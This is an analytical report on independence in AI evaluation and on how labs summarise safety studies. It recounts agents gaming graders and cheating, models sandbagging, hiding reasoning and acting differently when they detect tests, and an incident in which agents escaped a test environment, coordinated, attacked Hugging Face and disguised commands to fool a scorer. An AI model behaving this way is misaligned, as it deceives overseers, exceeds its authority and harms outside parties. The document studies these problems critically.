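An evaluator may also hold back because of its own interests. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that this standard has serious loopholes. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the company they are assessing or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left such a job or hope to get one. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

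Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR could still correctly answer "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's evidence came from METR's own published disclosures, which went beyond what that question required. A less scrupulous organization could have given the same answer without mentioning the job discussions.

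An evaluator's ties to a competitor of the lab it assesses can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman points out that two American heart associations are stricter. Their guideline panel members with ties to a competing company may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is accurate, Goodfire has had financial dealings with both companies.

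Disclosure rules help least against the pressure that comes from hoping for future access. An evaluator that wants to test a lab's next model has a reason to avoid offending the lab, even if it takes no money and fully controls its report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, and METR's account of its own restraint suggests that the pressure exists. Transluce is about to face it, because OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. Transluce may therefore be writing up the first assessment while it negotiates access for the second. OpenAI could relieve much of that pressure by committing to the terms of the second assessment before it sees the first report.

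## How labs credit outside research and treat findings against their plans

Even a narrow outside test can make a model look safer, because readers may take the tester's name as a sign of approval. METR had this problem with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model's system card said that the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR, had tested early versions, and some people came to think of METR as an auditor.

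In 2024, METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to correct the impression that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. The tests had been informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

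OpenAI disclosed these limits in its system card. It said that the centre could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was better in ways that mattered to the tests. It also listed what the centre would still have to do before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangers. OpenAI's wording alone therefore doesn't explain the confusion. Readers probably remembered who ran the test more clearly than what it covered.

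METR, which describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, has now worked with five companies on pilot risk assessments. It runs on donations, though companies give it free access to their models. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called its Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. Its criticism can also change what a lab publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, METR (2026) issued a second version of the review to cover revisions it expected Anthropic to make. A lab that cites METR today can often point to far more work by METR than OpenAI could in 2023, but the terms of access vary so much that readers can learn little about a particular test from METR's name alone.

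### Safety research with commercial uses

Outside research can also help a lab in ways the lab has no need to mention. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is an example. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a skilled person, has a model attempt them, and works out the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. If that length is h, the estimated chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

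1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1 and a horizon of one hour, a model would complete two-thirds of half-hour tasks, half of one-hour tasks and a third of two-hour tasks.

People worried about AI see a rising time horizon on METR's graph as a warning that models are getting better at working for long periods without help, while customers and investors see it as a score for the product. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, suggests that the graph may have influenced large investment decisions, but it cites only anecdotes. It also says that safety researchers were changing their forecasts and priorities too readily because of the graph.

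During 2025, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four, but METR's set contained only 14 tasks between those lengths. Most of them were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which labs were already training models to do for other reasons. A lab could therefore raise its score without trying to, and without improving as much at other long tasks. The estimates were also very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

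A METR employee replied that the upward trend did not depend on the formula, since other curves gave a similar result, and the author largely accepted this. One of the measure's creators agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into it.

Another commenter showed how much the choice of units matters. Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and OpenAI's older o3 scored about 66%, which looks like a modest improvement on a graph of scores but is roughly a tripling on a graph of time horizons. Both graphs use the same results, but a lab looking for investors would prefer the one of time horizons and a sceptic would prefer the one of scores.

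Sometimes safety research improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. *On closed-door AI safety research* recounts that researchers intended it to align models, but it also made possible the chatbots that labs now sell. Businesses also want honest models. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, says that a company buying AI needs it to tell everyone the truth, "particularly when they don't want to hear it."

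Research can make models both safer and more profitable, and a lab that funds it for both reasons is doing nothing wrong. But outsiders learn little about a lab's priorities from safety work it would have funded for profit alone. They would learn more from its spending on questions with no commercial use, such as how today's methods might fail on far more powerful models, a question Gao thinks lab researchers neglect.

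### Safety research that labs do not publish

*On closed-door AI safety research* also collects accounts, mostly from 2025, of what labs keep to themselves. Current and former staff agree that some safety research stays unpublished, but they have different impressions of how much and why.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Gao said OpenAI published most of its research relevant to human extinction, though he warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Both could be right, because French-Owen's definition of safety work included practical work on problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to extinction risks.

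A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A preference for publishing solved problems can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate. Suppose a team finds 30 problems, solves 10 and publishes only those 10. To outsiders, the team will appear to solve every problem it finds, although it solves only a third.

The post also cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that authors had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Publication figures fit this account. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that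 companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They noted that the company had also shifted from pure research towards building Gemini, which could explain part of the fall.

Two senior people at Anthropic described its publication practices more favourably. One said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally very free to publish, but had to weigh the benefit against the time it takes to write a paper.

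*On closed-door AI safety research* speculates that a lab might hold back a safety method to be "the only safe lab", or save it for when regulation tightens. A lab might also hide a method that is too expensive to use, since critics would ask why it wasn't using it. The author calls parts of the post speculative and thinks that ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, probably explain most unpublished work. Labs also have good reasons for secrecy, because publishing might help attackers and models trained on papers about misbehaving AI might learn to misbehave.

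Outsiders have to guess what a lab is already doing. They may spend a year repeating its work, or avoid an obvious question because they assume a lab is studying it.

### Anthropic's test of automated alignment researchers

Labs also have to decide what to do with published arguments against their own plans, such as the plan to have AI do alignment research. Many people at the labs expect human safety researchers to fall behind once AI does most of the work of building new AI, so they want AI to take over the safety research too. OpenAI announced this goal in 2023. Jan Leike, who helped lead that effort, now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He thinks building a trustworthy AI that is as good as people at alignment research would be "much easier" than aligning superhuman AI directly. But the alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no standard test for whether a model is ready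 for this work.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of part of the plan, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, AI agents tried to fix ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get around a model's safety training.

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 then read the code and rejected any method that used test data or imitated a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent used it to train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the score before trying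 again.

A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% closed half the gap to 100%, so it scored 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five tests. For scores of 0.8 and 0.2, this is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, below the ordinary average of 0.5. A zero on any test makes the mean zero, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

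The top method for each of the ten problems also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers experienced in AI safety, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems and spent up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues said this was not a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so part of it was probably luck.

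Agents did no better when given a human idea to start from. Chen and colleagues took this to suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But all the agents had read the survey of earlier research, which is itself a form of guidance. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single run on flattery, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the improved model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the ten problems in the study. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

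The fixes also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version, reports in an appendix that this ability fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every method passed the check for lost abilities because each fall was within the margin of error. But if the changes were only noise, all ten would be falls about once in a thousand times, or about once in thirty if all the runs on the same small model rose or fell together. The researchers acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged.

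### The case against automating alignment research

Three months before Anthropic's study, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could go catastrophically wrong even if the AI doing it had no hidden aims (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They considered a lab that uses each generation of AI to help judge whether the next is safe.

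Some of this work, such as writing code that runs, is easy to check. Other parts are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether today's honesty tests show that a much more powerful model will be honest. Releasing the model to find out would not be safe.

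People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. If training rewards AI for work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no human reviewer thinks to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested.

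A lab could also reach the wrong conclusion from papers that are all sound. Suppose it starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, and each reassuring paper doubles the odds that the model is not. Ten independent papers would give odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption and would succeed or fail together, they count as only one paper, which gives odds of 2 to 1 and leaves the probability of scheming at about 33%. Papers by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and some of these may have gone unnoticed.

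In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such errors. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a lab would release a dangerous model before anyone found the error. They ran no experiments, so their paper shows how the plan could fail but not how likely that is. They do cite evidence that current models misreport their work, including OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. They also suggest ways to make automated research safer, such as testing agents on completed research projects whose results the agents have not seen.

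### How Anthropic's researchers answered

Chen and colleagues cite the British paper twice and thank Bowkis for feedback. Bowkis and colleagues had in turn thanked Leike for reviewing theirs.

The first citation helps to justify the study's design. Chen and colleagues write that fixing measurable failures is comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. The second is in their section on limitations, where they say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. They have therefore not turned a warning into an endorsement. Their answers to the individual objections are uneven:

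| Concern raised by Bowkis and colleagues | What Chen and colleagues did about it |
|---|---|
| People judge fuzzy tasks badly | Studied only failures with existing tests, and warned against generalising further |
| AI learns to make errors that reviewers miss | Used a hidden test, and audits that played no part in choosing the method |
| AI produces more work than people can check | Required a short paper on every method, but left most of the checking to AI |
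| Copies of one AI share blind spots | Did not discuss this among the study's limitations |

Shared blind spots deserved more attention, because Claude models did nearly every job in the study. They carried out the research, approved the code, looked for cheating, ran the simulated conversations and judged the results. If Claude models tend to overlook some kind of bad behaviour, several of these checks could fail together. Tests with fixed scoring rules give some protection, but a language model graded the answers on other tests.

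The blog version makes broader claims in places. Its title says automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, and leaves out the restriction to well-characterised ones. It also says "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." But people chose the benchmarks, and a bad choice could make a useless fix look successful. The paper is more careful on both points. It is unclear which version came first, so the researchers may have corrected themselves or simplified the text for a wider audience.

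Overall, Anthropic's researchers treated this objection fairly, and a reader of their paper could easily find the argument against the larger plan. This does not show that the objection affects what Anthropic does, because a company can cite its critics accurately and still go ahead before anyone has solved the problems they raise.

### Effects on outside researchers' beliefs and choice of subject

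Critics fear that labs' influence changes what outside researchers believe and study. Most studies of this influence count citations and topics or analyse companies' language, so they provide only indirect evidence about beliefs.

Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI research by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions:

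| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Outside researchers pay attention to the labs' work but don't necessarily agree with it. They may cite a paper to criticise it, or because only a lab could have studied the model in question.

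*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), an analysis of about 49,800 papers, found that work funded by large technology companies was becoming less common at top conferences but more influential, as measured by citations. The researchers said their measure could not fully explain why.

Strauss and colleagues also found that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think spread from the labs to universities. Labs may have set the agenda for everyone, or academics may have avoided these subjects because companies hold most of the data on how people use AI. Paper counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

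*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and controlling them rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 18% to less than 1%. The paper links these changes to the spread of large language models and chatbots. The labs helped cause the shift in research by building many of the systems that researchers now study, but they could have done so without framing evidence selectively.

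Research on social media offers a closer parallel to what critics fear. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the studies it examined had ties to industry. These ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies steered attention from their products to their users, but the researchers could not show that industry money had caused it.

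In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users and governments, but left it unclear who would answer for actual harm. The companies also compared their work to monitoring nuclear power stations and testing aircraft. De and colleagues think these comparisons help the companies look like the natural authorities on AI safety.

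De and colleagues write that corporate framing also shapes AI safety research, but they studied the documents, not the people who read them. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and suggest surveys or experiments to find out how audiences respond. Some experts quoted in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) worry about the rigour and neutrality of industry research, but their opinions do not show that it has misled anyone. One expert thought that AI safety researchers were probably prejudiced against traditional academia, which could make them trust labs too much even if the labs did nothing to encourage it.

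An experiment could test the effect on beliefs. Half of a group of outside safety researchers, chosen at random, would read a lab's summary of a study. The others would read an equally long summary by someone with no stake in the result. Both groups would then estimate how often the model would misbehave in a new test. If those who read the lab's summary gave consistently lower estimates, the lab's framing would probably be the cause. The test results would show which group was more accurate. The effect on what researchers choose to study would be harder to isolate, because that choice also depends on jobs, funding and which models they can use.

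## Whether lab summaries match the studies they describe

Without such an experiment, readers can compare a lab's account of a result with the original study or with an outside account of the same matter. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 allow this comparison because in each, someone outside the lab wrote in detail about the same evidence. The gaps between the accounts range from the placement of one caveat to a company's first explanation of why its AI agents attacked another business.

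### Training models not to act covertly

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a joint study of a way to make models scheme less. A hidden aim is hard to observe, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations covering more than 180 situations. Different researchers had built the tests and the training exercises separately, to see whether the effect of the training extended to unfamiliar situations.

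Both organisations reported the same steep fall in covert actions. Apollo also reported how often the models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test:

| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The researchers confirmed this by editing o3's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed thoughts about being tested, and less often when they added them.

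OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives this caveat in the sentence after the headline figures and later in its own section. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives it in the opening paragraph. OpenAI called the reduction "a significant win", while Apollo judged the method insufficient for future models. The text of OpenAI's post also mentions the rise in awareness without giving the rates. Still, these differences are small, and only someone who stopped reading OpenAI's post before the figures, or quoted them without the next sentence, would miss the caveat.

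Each organisation also left out something unfavourable that the other included. OpenAI tried the new training on conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, where deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI said it did not fully understand why the improvement was smaller. Apollo's post does not mention this result, but it describes two experiments missing from OpenAI's. In one, the researchers gave o4-mini a secret goal of sabotaging its successor, and the new training then suppressed that goal largely but not completely. In the other, further training in skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo helped to run the study, so its post is a check on how OpenAI presented the results but not on the results.

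Apollo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the caveat mattered. If the models would otherwise have acted covertly every time they mentioned being tested, the rate of covert action after training would be at most 0.4% + 4.5% = 4.9% for o3 and 0.3% + 5.5% = 5.8% for o4-mini. Both are below the original rates, so stated awareness of being tested cannot explain the whole improvement. But a model may notice a test without saying so, and these figures put no limit on how much that contributed.

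Later joint work made the caveat look more serious. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3's reasoning about graders and monitors had increased during reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. Schoen works at Apollo and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI, and both organisations published the same text, so their presentations don't differ.

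The alignment training that followed did not reliably stop o3 from reasoning about graders. In a test with an impossible coding task, the share of responses with such reasoning fell only slightly, from 62.1% before alignment training to 58.3% in the released model. In a test of whether o3 would deliberately do badly, the share rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Both measures fell close to zero in a test about falsifying logs, but the researchers could not tell whether o3 had better motives or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

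Another joint paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), found that the reinforcement learning OpenAI uses in practice makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

By September 2026, a model's awareness of being tested could account for an entire result. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises a three-day test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples. The calculation that worked for o3 cannot rule out that all of Astra's improvement came from noticing the tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. A summary of Astra's results should therefore put the caveat before the figures, though putting it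 in the sentence after them was reasonable in 2025.

### The "Hot Mess" paper

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic's fellows programme for safety researchers, asks whether more capable models fail in consistent or erratic ways. The researchers divided a model's error into two parts. Bias is the part that recurs whenever the model faces the same question, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

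incoherence = variance / (bias + variance)

By this definition, a model can become more incoherent even as its bias and variance both fall. If a small model has 30 units of bias and 10 of variance, its incoherence is 10/40, or 0.25. If a larger one has 1 unit of bias and 3 of variance, its incoherence is 3/4, or 0.75. The larger model makes a tenth of the error and is less erratic, but its incoherence is three times as high.

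The researchers measured incoherence in models of several sizes, using multiple-choice exams and a task in which models imitated a simple mathematical procedure step by step. They wrote in the abstract that the effect of size depended on the experiment, but larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". They concluded that making models larger was unlikely to eliminate incoherence by itself.

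The accompanying blog post went much further than the paper. It said that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than the determined pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. Its example was an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The post argued that this makes research on badly chosen training goals relatively more important, and research on restraining an AI that perfectly pursues the wrong goal less important.

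In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic on LessWrong objected that the results did not support even the abstract's emphasis. In most experiments, incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell in four of five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest. Incoherence did rise with size in the imitation task, but there the smaller models failed because they lacked ability. The critic thought this was almost no evidence of how a superintelligent AI with bad goals would behave.

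The critic also objected to the word "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as 99.9% incoherent even though it would hardly ever be wrong, while a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. In ordinary English, an incoherent AI is one too muddled to carry out a plan, which the experiments did not measure.

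The researchers had also argued mathematically that AI would not become a system that steadily pursues a fixed goal without considerable effort, because such systems are a vanishingly small share of all possible systems that change over time. The critic's rebuttal, which the critic had Claude Opus 4.5 write, was that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them because it is a directed search, not a random draw.

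The critic accepted that the researchers could honestly have reported more incoherence on longer tasks. Another reader doubted that this revealed much about the models, because a longer chain of reasoning can make more answer choices look plausible, whichever model writes it.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially the alignment of superintelligence. The team planned to revise the paper and the blog post. The critic, who admitted to writing in a hurry, had also made corrections, mostly about how the paper reported its own results, after a reader objected.

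The blog post therefore went far beyond the study, by an author's own account. The experiment tested whether wrong answers vary, and the researchers turned it into advice about what the field should work on. The exaggeration suits a company that builds powerful AI, since a machine prone to accidents sounds less alarming than one with the wrong goals. But the researchers also warned in the post that industrial accidents can cause serious harm, and people with no stake in an AI company exaggerate striking results too.

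### METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

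Anthropic summarised the outcome: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that five of the 16 participants had at first given a more worrying answer. It contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become less impressed by the model on reflection.

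METR pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Following up selectively can bias a survey even without pressure. Anthropic contacted only the people with worrying answers, so the number of worrying answers could only go down, even though some of the other eleven might also have misread the question.

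METR then learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. It therefore called Anthropic's sentence inaccurate, because only 15 of the 16 participants had put the chance below 50%.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, for instance if it ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, because it expected models to automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

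METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it doing so. Much of the evidence from public use could not have existed in February. Anthropic had also privately given METR material that pointed towards lower risk, including examples of the model's mistakes, so some of what the public did not see would have helped Anthropic's case.

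METR wrote a second version of its review that allowed for the corrections it expected from Anthropic. In that version, it dropped the complaint it had rated as significant, about the employee who had not answered directly. It also dropped a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools, which made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was. It kept its criticisms of the survey's design and the wider argument.

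Because of these changes, METR now writes in its summary that it "did not have any issues with Anthropic's presentation of the available evidence." METR explains in a footnote that this assumes a correction, and describes both dropped complaints in an appendix. The summary is true, but someone who read only that could easily conclude that Anthropic had described its survey accurately from the start.

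Anthropic's conclusion held up, but its public evidence was too weak to establish it. Its one-sentence summary of the survey also overstated how much the employees agreed.

### Two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when its agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. An agent is a running copy of a model working on a task, so one model can run as thousands of agents. OpenAI (2026) published a first account on July 21 and a fuller one, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. The same day, METR published the outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it wrote with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

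| | OpenAI, July 21 | OpenAI, August 26 | METR and Redwood, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A combination of models, with no number of agents | Agents sharing a message board and calling themselves a "swarm" | About 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of them in the attack |
| Motive | To obtain the test's solutions | To look up solutions, and to satisfy a grader they had misunderstood | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
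| Evidence | Preliminary internal findings | Internal records of training and testing from May to July | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly all from one week |

Agents that were supposed to work alone had found one another and organised large joint projects, but the July account gave readers little idea of the scale. One of the outside investigators later recalled assuming from it that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had spawned several helpers. OpenAI described the cooperation at length in August, though its opening summary still referred only to "several" models. METR gave the number of agents in its first finding. Three days later, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) gave the same figures. The article credited both investigations, but the headline named only OpenAI.

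OpenAI's August account was fuller about how long the trouble lasted. In it, OpenAI dated the first unauthorised message to May 12 and described events up to July 19, when agents gained control of a computing cluster inside the company.

The accounts differ more on motive. To pass an ExploitGym exercise, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. In July, OpenAI wrote that its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions. But METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate every flag. After reading the benchmark's paper, they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. The attack grew out of their efforts to fool that scorer, and they seemed to be looking more for information about how it worked than for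 solutions.

The check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

In August, OpenAI described this mistake too, and wrote that beliefs about the grader had kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. But it still began its explanation by calling the search for solutions online "a primary driver". Both motives may be real, since at least one agent looked for solutions on another company's platform before the attack on Hugging Face began. The difference in emphasis matters because the two motives call for different remedies. Guarding the answers better can stop agents from stealing them, but it will not solve the more general problem of agents that study how to deceive whoever checks their work.

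The three outside investigators worked under tight limits. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days there, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them more data when they questioned how complete the first sets were. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, which was the week of the attack but only about a tenth of the period that OpenAI's account covers. Their review did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI, the earlier incidents in training or the company's response. They could not question the model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

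They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. Some of the evidence was also false. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised at least one command as a different one. All the disguises METR found were small in scale.

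OpenAI could see far more, including how often its models had cheated or sent unauthorised messages during months of training, so no one outside the company has checked its explanation of how the behaviour arose. On the day the reports came out, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

The two August accounts are also not fully separate. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that METR's outside assessment informed its own analysis. METR changed some of its report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which could also redact non-public information. Where the two accounts agree, the confirmation is therefore weaker than if the two investigations had been conducted without contact.

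OpenAI's July account was seriously incomplete about scale and misleading about motive, but the company's incomplete understanding at the time is a more likely explanation than selective framing. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, and METR noted that the company's understanding was still changing weeks later. Later findings had filled in most of the missing information by August. A notice at the top of the July post now points readers to those findings, but the original explanation still appears below it.

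### OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide such thoughts. OpenAI found that it had accidentally taken this risk while training several recent models, by using AI graders that could see the reasoning as well as the results. It disclosed the mistake in a post and concluded that the models' reasoning had probably not become much less informative.

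OpenAI shared an early draft with Redwood Research, which published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the reviewer had about the affected models because of the accidental grading.

That evidence was of two main kinds. First, OpenAI had found no measurable difference between the scores of graders that saw the reasoning and graders that did not. Second, its measure of how well an observer could detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and found no difference in this measure, but it did not repeat the training of the more capable GPT-5.4 Thinking.

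Redwood thought this ruled out a large effect but not a small, dangerous one. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Redwood supposed that the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those attempts and was marked down each time. In a million training attempts, the grader would have scored 15,000 and penalized 15 for such a mention. OpenAI's measurements would miss an effect this rare, but over a long enough training run the model might learn to stop mentioning such wishes. Redwood estimated a chance of about 3% that the mistake had taught the models to hide bad goals or do something similar.

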